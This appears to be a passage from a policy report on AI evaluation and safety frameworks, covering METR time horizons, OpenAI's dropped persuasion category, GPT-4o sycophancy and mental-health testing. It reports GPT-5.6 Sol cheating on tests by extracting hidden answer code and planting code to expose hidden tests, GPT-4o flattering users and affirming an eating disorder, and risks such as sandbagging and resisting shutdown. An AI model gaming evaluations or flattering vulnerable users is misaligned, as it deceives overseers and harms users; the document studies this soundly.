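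Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, took a third course by keeping the benchmark while labelling it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. It updated its software for running the benchmark eleven days after OpenAI's withdrawal. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, well below the 16.4% that OpenAI found by checking only part of the set. Epoch also documents that developers had been loosely comparing scores from different subsets of the problems. Some problems would not run on every company's computers, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch itself uses 484.

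Each of the three could withdraw its own support, but none could stop anyone else from running the test. The authors could still remove the 82 flawed problems, a partial retirement like those San Joaquin and colleagues propose, but this would fix only the grading and not the leakage. For a test with both faults, a warning label like Epoch's seems a reasonable compromise because it preserves the series of scores for researchers who want it and warns everyone else.

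### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time-horizon suite avoids one of these difficulties, because METR owns the tasks, keeps some private and runs the tests itself. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with 170 tasks. It checked its main result using SWE-bench Verified and developers' estimates of how long each fix would take.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the curve is

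P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would be expected to succeed at two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model can run unattended. It also notes that the human times are those of a newcomer or contractor, and that somebody who knows the code would be faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. They also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, unlike most jobs.

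A fixed set of problems saturates when the best models solve nearly all of them. METR's scale has no maximum, but its task suite has a similar limit. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is beyond the suite's range, and METR has to extend the curve to lengths where it has little or no data.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on a forum, points out that even the original suite had only 14 tasks in a key range of lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a time horizon of 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours. The critic could work this out because METR had published the details of its tasks.

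In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, and the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed these shifts to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A developer that made the same change to its own safety test could shift its results just as much without changing its models, which is a good reason to publish results from both the old and new suites, as METR did.

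The following month, METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Three results for one model

Cheating exposed a further weakness in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

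| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's, an older model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

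Each of the three rules has a drawback, and the best choice depends on the threat model. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure probably understates a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though finding hidden files and getting round restrictions are themselves dangerous skills if the threat is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. A single horizon figure therefore cannot suit every threat model.

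METR called none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but a trend is a weak basis for ruling out the case that matters most, a model that departs from it. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a right to review the post before publication, and reported that the review had not changed its conclusions.

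### Longer tasks, and tasks without a right answer

METR published a broader set of results on 20 November 2026, six months after its 16-hour notice. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research and warn in the full title that these are "getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is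 well beyond the old limit, but human times for tasks that long are expensive to measure, and METR was already relying on estimates for most of its eight-hour tasks in January.

The update also includes tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results did not surprise him.

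Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart has made models look far more useful than they are. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a stronger objection to people who extend the trend to all work than to METR, which had reported from the start that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap.

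The threat these tests are supposed to track always involved judgment. A model that sped up AI research on its own would have to choose good questions and recognise useful results, as well as write working code. METR began with tasks that a program could grade. In January it said the suite needed more work because it had too few tasks that new models could not do. METR seems to have widened its scope more because models had outgrown its tasks than because of any new account of the danger.

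## Persuasion: dropped by OpenAI, added by Google DeepMind

In its first safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. It dropped persuasion in version 2, on 15 April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, which it calls harmful manipulation, to its framework. The two companies were building comparable models and could read the same research, so they probably disagreed more about what a safety framework is for than about the evidence.

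The 2023 framework had four levels for persuasion, as for its other risks. A model at the top level, Critical, could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likens the next level down, High, to roughly the skill of a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI's models had reached only Medium, the second-lowest level, when the company dropped the category.

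### Two tiers of risk

Under the explicit test OpenAI set in version 2, a risk becomes a Tracked Category if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria. Three risks met them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests every covered model for these risks before release, publishes the results for major releases, and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold.

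Below these are the Research Categories, for risks that fail the test but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI listed five:

- long-range autonomy, meaning long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
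- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

For these OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

Persuasion is in neither tier. Its absence from the second is harder to explain, because that tier includes risks that nobody can yet measure well, such as nuclear weapons. To leave persuasion out altogether, OpenAI must have thought that persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, or that other policies would handle it better. The published explanation supports either reading. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they fail.

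### Persuasion against the five criteria

To count as plausible, a risk needs only an identifiable causal path from the model's ability to severe harm. Fraudsters could use persuasive chatbots to run investment scams on a huge scale, or a hostile group could use them to talk people out of vaccination during an epidemic. Both paths qualify, although they depend on many people's decisions and so are less certain to end in severe harm than the release of a pathogen.

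The severity criterion is harder to apply. The epidemic campaign could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm by causing thousands of deaths. A manipulated election might not, however serious it was, because the definition covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage but not loss of political control. Much of what people fear about persuasion is therefore out of scope because of the kind of harm it does, and no test result could bring it back into scope.

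OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if it can build or adopt tests that "closely track" the potential for severe harm. It had been rating its models on persuasion, so it could measure some aspect of it, but a chatbot that shifts opinions on tax policy may be no use for causing mass deaths. A similar gap separates answering laboratory questions from making a weapon, though the gap for persuasion looks wider.

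Persuasion can count as a net new risk under OpenAI's definition, even though propaganda and fraud are old. The outcome must have been out of reach with tools such as those of 2021, and OpenAI says this includes its scale, its cost and the type of person behind it. Individual conversations with millions of voters, at a price a small campaign could afford, would qualify.

The last criterion requires that the severe harm is immediate, or is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. Persuasion usually works slowly and opponents can respond, so it fails on a strict reading. Mowshowitz found no other technical ground for excluding it. OpenAI applied the criterion less strictly to AI self-improvement, which it included as a "potentially irremediable" risk with consequences that are hard to predict. Persuasion might also have qualified under that looser reading.

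### Where OpenAI put the risk instead

In its change log, OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document that sets out how its models should behave), its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being. For the wider problem, it pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

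These policies mostly restrict how people use a model, whereas the framework had restricted the model itself. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained High, or continue training one while its risk remained Critical. Under version 2, the company does not have to delay a release, however persuasive the model is. Investigators can find an influence operation only after somebody has started it. Because OpenAI promises to publish test results only for Tracked Categories, outsiders also lost a regular measurement that might have shown whether the new arrangement was working.

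### Who had the power to remove it

Under an appendix to version 2, OpenAI changes the framework the same way it makes decisions about models. The internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate ("OpenAI Leadership" in the appendix) decides. The group also approves the threat model for each Tracked Category.

The group has limited independence. Leadership appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms, and the chair makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot "filibuster", according to the appendix. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions or order a different course. Board oversight is the only check in the document that leadership cannot override, but the board has to choose to use it.

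OpenAI can change its framework without outside approval. When it assesses which risks to track, it takes in feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate". Employees may report suspected violations of the framework, but a change made through the proper procedure isn't a violation. The change log includes the removal of persuasion but not what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

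Mowshowitz concluded that leadership can revise the framework however it wants, though he gave OpenAI credit for being open about this. He had wanted the testing team, the advisory group, leadership and the board each to be able to stop a release or a training run alone. His proposal concerns decisions about models. If it were extended to changes of scope, removing a risk would be much harder, but any of the four could also block adding one, unless additions had an easier route.

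### Can people undo persuasion?

Mowshowitz had praised the 2023 framework for including persuasion, which he said comparable frameworks lacked. He accepts part of the reasoning behind the fifth criterion, that if society can deal with a harm after it starts, this is a good reason to leave it out. But he objects that persuasion may remove the wish to deal with it, because people who have changed their minds don't usually want someone to change them back. A model at the old Critical level could also convince the people talking to it, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was nowhere near that level.

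This argument works better for a country's voters than for the few people who decide whether to release a model or switch one off. Voters hear from many sides, and rivals have good reason to keep arguing with them. The people making decisions about a model are a smaller target, and their mistakes could be much harder to correct. OpenAI described its old category in terms of political views and influence operations, which barely covers attempts to persuade these people. The research category for undermining safeguards mentions deception, so it may cover some of them.

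He also objects to the requirement that a risk be measurable. He argues that a risk still exists even if quantifying it requires more research, so OpenAI should track such risks by explicit judgment and treat a model as High whenever it suspects the model might be. This would have kept persuasion in the framework, but it would also leave more decisions to the judgment of the leadership he distrusts, and outsiders can check test scores more easily than suspicions.

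OpenAI explained that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company was also releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. Persuasion is hard to test this way because the best tests need human volunteers. Every additional category also takes time from the people who work on pathogens and cyberattacks. Even Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear weapons on grounds of priority.

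That is a good argument for a short list of Tracked Categories. It is a much weaker argument against putting persuasion in the second tier, where OpenAI would only have had to do some research and occasionally publish a summary.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind added manipulation in the third version of its framework, published on 22 September 2025. The first two versions came out in May 2024 and February 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new "Critical Capability Level", the company's term for a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of its interactions with people. This must also result in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

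Flynn and colleagues present the threshold as a product of the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios at the time that it had developed a new set of evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This fits the idea that a risk enters a framework once somebody can test for it. Outside pressure may also have played a part, since the European Union's code of practice, published that July, also names harmful manipulation, though the announcement doesn't cite the code.

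Google DeepMind kept the threshold in the next revision, version 3.1, in April 2026. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) labels the threshold "exploratory", calls the research behind it "nascent" and warns that it may change substantially. In late July the company's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* still listed 3.1 as the newest version.

Google DeepMind describes manipulation as a slower harm and thinks society can defend itself, the two points that count most against persuasion under OpenAI's fifth criterion. But it uses them to decide how well to protect a model from theft, and concludes that very costly security isn't justified. OpenAI excludes a risk that fails any one of its five criteria. Google DeepMind includes a risk when early research suggests that future models are among the most likely sources of serious harm, and then adjusts its response. The adjustment for manipulation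 was small, since version 3.1 recommends the same security level for it as for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

If a model reached the threshold, the company would have to apply safeguards, write a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough) and get internal approval before a general release. The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or quantify severe harm. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though none for manipulation. A model that did moderate harm through manipulation would therefore not trigger the framework.

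The company published its test methods six months after it set the threshold. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, assigned each person at random to a group, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. One group had no AI, one talked to a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, and one talked to a model explicitly told to do so. The tasks included simulated investments and choices between dietary supplements.

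Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models did worst on health. This makes it hard to set a single threshold, because a model might be dangerous in finance and harmless in medicine. King cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind still based its testing of Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations, so the difficulty of measuring persuasion did not stop it from testing.

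Google DeepMind discloses less than OpenAI about who decides which risks its framework covers, including who could remove persuasion. It promises to review the framework at least once a year and to submit changes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, says readers cannot tell who could block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

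### AI against debaters and canvassers

A large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), has since tested how persuasive current models are compared with several groups of human persuaders. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford. They released the paper as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September.

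In the first three of four experiments, volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 volunteers.

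The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. They found the best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the ten proposals and were paid for time to research them. Most of the debaters later returned for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

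| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison with the AI conversations in the same experiment. On the same comparison, the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive the debaters were.

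The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Volunteers could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The design may have exaggerated the gap, because the researchers disabled pasting, so the humans could not use prepared text as a real campaign would.

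In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

OpenAI dropped persuasion 14 months before the preprint, so it could not have known these results. But they are relevant to whether persuasion should stay out of its framework, which OpenAI has been rewriting since August 2026. The results make it much easier to argue that the risk is net new, because a campaign can now buy better-than-expert persuasion without hiring experts. They also show that researchers can measure persuasion, at least in text. But the experiments took seven months and measured opinions and small gifts, which are far from OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

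On the fifth criterion, the follow-up mostly supports OpenAI. Among the 2,782 volunteers who rated their proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This suggests that one conversation does not usually change someone's mind permanently. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and they leave open whether repeated conversations, such as those regular chatbot users have, would sustain or compound the effect. A temporary change of belief can also cause lasting harm, because a person who votes or transfers their savings the next morning cannot undo that when the effect wears off.

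The study also casts some doubt on the measures OpenAI chose instead. Standards for recording where content came from help people recognise AI output, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also point out that AI companies could themselves gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning applies to its customers. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse by "threat actors", and the company considers background checks and access restrictions adequate protection against misuse by insiders. Neither company's published threat model includes a decision by its own leadership to use a persuasive model for political ends.

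## Sycophancy and emotional reliance: harms found after release

On 24 April 2025, nine days after dropping persuasion from its safety framework, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

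OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI tested, and what it missed

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer explanation of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training that scores each answer on several weighted signals, such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

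As an invented example, suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the users' signal adds two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the answer loses 0.4 points overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it gains 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the main one in roughly this way, and that changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

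Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests checked for dangerous answers, and some of these tests could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to see how they liked it.

None of these specifically measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. With sycophancy, the person at risk was a user with no bad intentions. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The Model Spec, which OpenAI had just begun relying on for part of its work on persuasion, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test to enforce that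 rule.

Some staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automated results were good and users in the A/B test liked it. It later called that decision wrong. The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to judge it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on such a test.

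OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### From research topic to routine test

Emotional reliance took longer to reach routine testing, and OpenAI still had no standard test for it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Later that month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might at first point a suicidal person to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules.

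On 27 October 2025, about six months after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its baseline tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Tests for suicide and self-harm already existed. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers or rating ChatGPT's.

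OpenAI also estimated how many users showed signs of each problem in a given week, but only as percentages. The counts in the table assume 800 million weekly users, roughly the figure the company gave that October.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
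|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low. GPT-3 scored low on TruthfulQA for a similar reason, because its errors had helped select the questions. OpenAI also used the same written definitions of good and bad answers to train the new model and to grade it.

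The clinicians' ratings support the same conclusion. On mental health, the automated test implies that bad answers fell by about 90% between August and October. Clinicians found a fall of 39% when they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version. The two figures come from different conversations and need not match, but one would expect a larger fall from a worse starting point. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

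### A small share of a very large number

The table does not count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people in it would have been in distress anyway, and a good answer may have helped some of them. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

The signs are so rare that even small detection errors can distort the estimates. Suppose 0.10% of users are suicidal, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one user in 2,000. It will report 0.15%, and a third of its flags will be false alarms. OpenAI says it tolerates some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases.

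Even so, the total harm could be large. If bad answers left, hypothetically, one in a thousand of those 1.2 million people gravely worse off, 1,200 people would be harmed in a single week. Nobody has published a real figure. But OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries and does not require them to happen at once, so this harm might qualify on size alone.

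Sycophancy fits the framework badly in other ways. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas sycophancy is a tendency, and a weak model can flatter as harmfully as a strong one. A death is irremediable, but OpenAI can prevent further deaths by changing the model, so the harm as a whole arguably fails the requirement that it be immediate or irremediable. The company's newer governance framework has a lower threshold of 50 deaths, but they must come from one incident. Fifty suicides in twenty countries over a year would not look like one incident, and showing that the chatbot had contributed to them would take careful research.

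### What moved the boundary

User complaints helped cause the April rollback within days. It is harder to separate their effect on the later tests from the effects of press reports and lawsuits. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* highlighted a Rolling Stone report on people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that the pattern predated the April update. A New York Times article on similar cases prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy that summer.

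In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and given him detailed instructions. In its post later that month, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to wait for its next major update before saying more, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to write sooner. This is the clearest evidence that outside events hurried the company, but the work had begun earlier. OpenAI had mentioned its research on emotional reliance in May, and by August it could report that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. The lawsuit and publicity probably affected the timing more than the choice of subject.

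OpenAI's defence in court is hard to reconcile with its safety work. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributed Raine's death partly to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", because its terms forbid asking for advice on self-harm. It also argued that the family had quoted the chat logs selectively, and that Raine had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11. No published verdict settles these claims. But OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it foresaw that people would ask for them.

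Most of the lawsuits came too late to explain the October 2025 tests. Seven more followed in California that November, and by December 2026 the state's courts were handling 33 together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, also came slightly too late. The governor signed it ten days after OpenAI deployed the improved model, though the company would have known the law was coming.

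State attorneys general may have had more influence on tests for teenagers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI had published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in August. On 30 October it issued a "Community safety report" with new protections for teenagers, according to its *Safety* news page. This timing is consistent with outside pressure, but OpenAI had been planning extra protections for teenagers since 2025.

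The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not, but also of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Such suits give a company reason to look for harm before a court does. They may also lead it to publish less, because a test score of 27% for a model that millions of people were using helps a plaintiff.

None of this changed the list of risks in the Preparedness Framework. By contrast, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, only weeks after a single cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

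### The tests in 2026

OpenAI now uses simulated users to test how ChatGPT handles mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Its earlier tests used conversations fixed in advance and graded only the last answer. In the new tests, a second model simulates a difficult user and responds to what ChatGPT writes, and every answer is graded. This makes the tests better suited to detecting the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted a year earlier.

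In August 2026 these tests showed a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the self-harm conversations were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The share of bad answers tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the change statistically significant but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers. It promised to monitor the model and investigate why the two results differed.

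The score measures single answers, so it may understate the problem for a person in a long conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 answers would contain at least one bad answer 49% of the time at the old rate and 88% at the new one. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the real figures would be lower. OpenAI also deliberately tested hard cases with its other safeguards switched off, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

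The reassuring result from real users is weaker evidence than it seems, because conversations that show signs of suicidal thinking are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages show such signs. A trial with 100,000 messages would contain about 50 of them, so a rise from one bad answer to three could easily be chance. OpenAI did not report the trial's size alongside the result.

The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when favourable results from users also outweighed a warning. This time OpenAI improved its process by publishing the warning and by counting bad answers given to real users instead of asking whether they liked the model. But in 2025 it had promised to block launches based on imperfect measurements even when A/B tests looked good, and that promise applied here.

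A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all three areas and in all six categories of tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance and eating disorders. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

That addition matters because harm may build up over months. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports on a boy who died in April 2026, and whose parents allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months. If the allegations are true, the harm happened after the new tests had become routine. Even a long simulated conversation is a poor test of gradual change across many separate chats.

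In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz complains more broadly that these tests measure only whether an answer violated OpenAI's policy, not how it affected the user. An answer can comply with the policy and still make a lonely user lonelier, and detecting this would require following real users over time.

### Does this belong in ordinary product testing?

There is a good case against making emotional reliance a tracked risk in OpenAI's framework, alongside biological weapons. A framework for severe risk exists because some harms must be prevented before release, whereas OpenAI withdrew the April update within days and can measure distress in its own traffic. Product teams can also add a test without first defining a capability threshold, which would make little sense for emotional reliance.

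But ordinary product testing relies heavily on whether customers like the product, and customers may like what harms them. Terrorists' satisfaction with a model does not count in favour of releasing it, but a flattering chatbot can win its A/B test and may keep people using it for longer. The company's test results and commercial interest can therefore both favour releasing a harmful model.

Quick withdrawal is also a weaker defence against slow harms than against obvious ones. Users noticed within hours that GPT-4o was calling them divine. But a model that made a few vulnerable people slightly more isolated each week might produce no complaints, and OpenAI could reverse the damage only if it was already measuring users' isolation.

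On balance, these harms belong in product testing, provided that the testing can stop a release. Makers of medicines and cars also test their own products, but they must follow rules set by outsiders and report serious injuries. OpenAI sets its own rules here and can change them in a blog post. It could at least publish in advance how large a fall in the self-harm score would stop a release. Such a limit would have required OpenAI in August 2026 to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol or find out before release why simulated and real users produced different results.

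## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: rules the company can amend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued eight more by July 2026. Anthropic's board has to approve a change to the policy before it is made, whereas OpenAI's board can reverse a change to its own framework after the chief executive has made it.

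### Who approves a change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, sets out the procedure for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing it, propose a change. The board decides whether to approve the change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees, separate from the shareholders, that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Board approval and consultation with the Trust have been part of the procedure since 2023.

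The policy requires no advance notice or public comment, so outsiders may first see a change on the day it takes effect. The Trust can't block a change either. Since April 2026 it has had stronger powers over Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models. The Trust can demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. But the Trust can't stop the board from deleting a threshold that the reviewer was going to examine. Because the Trust has a say in who sits on the board, it may have more influence over policy changes than the term "consultation" suggests.

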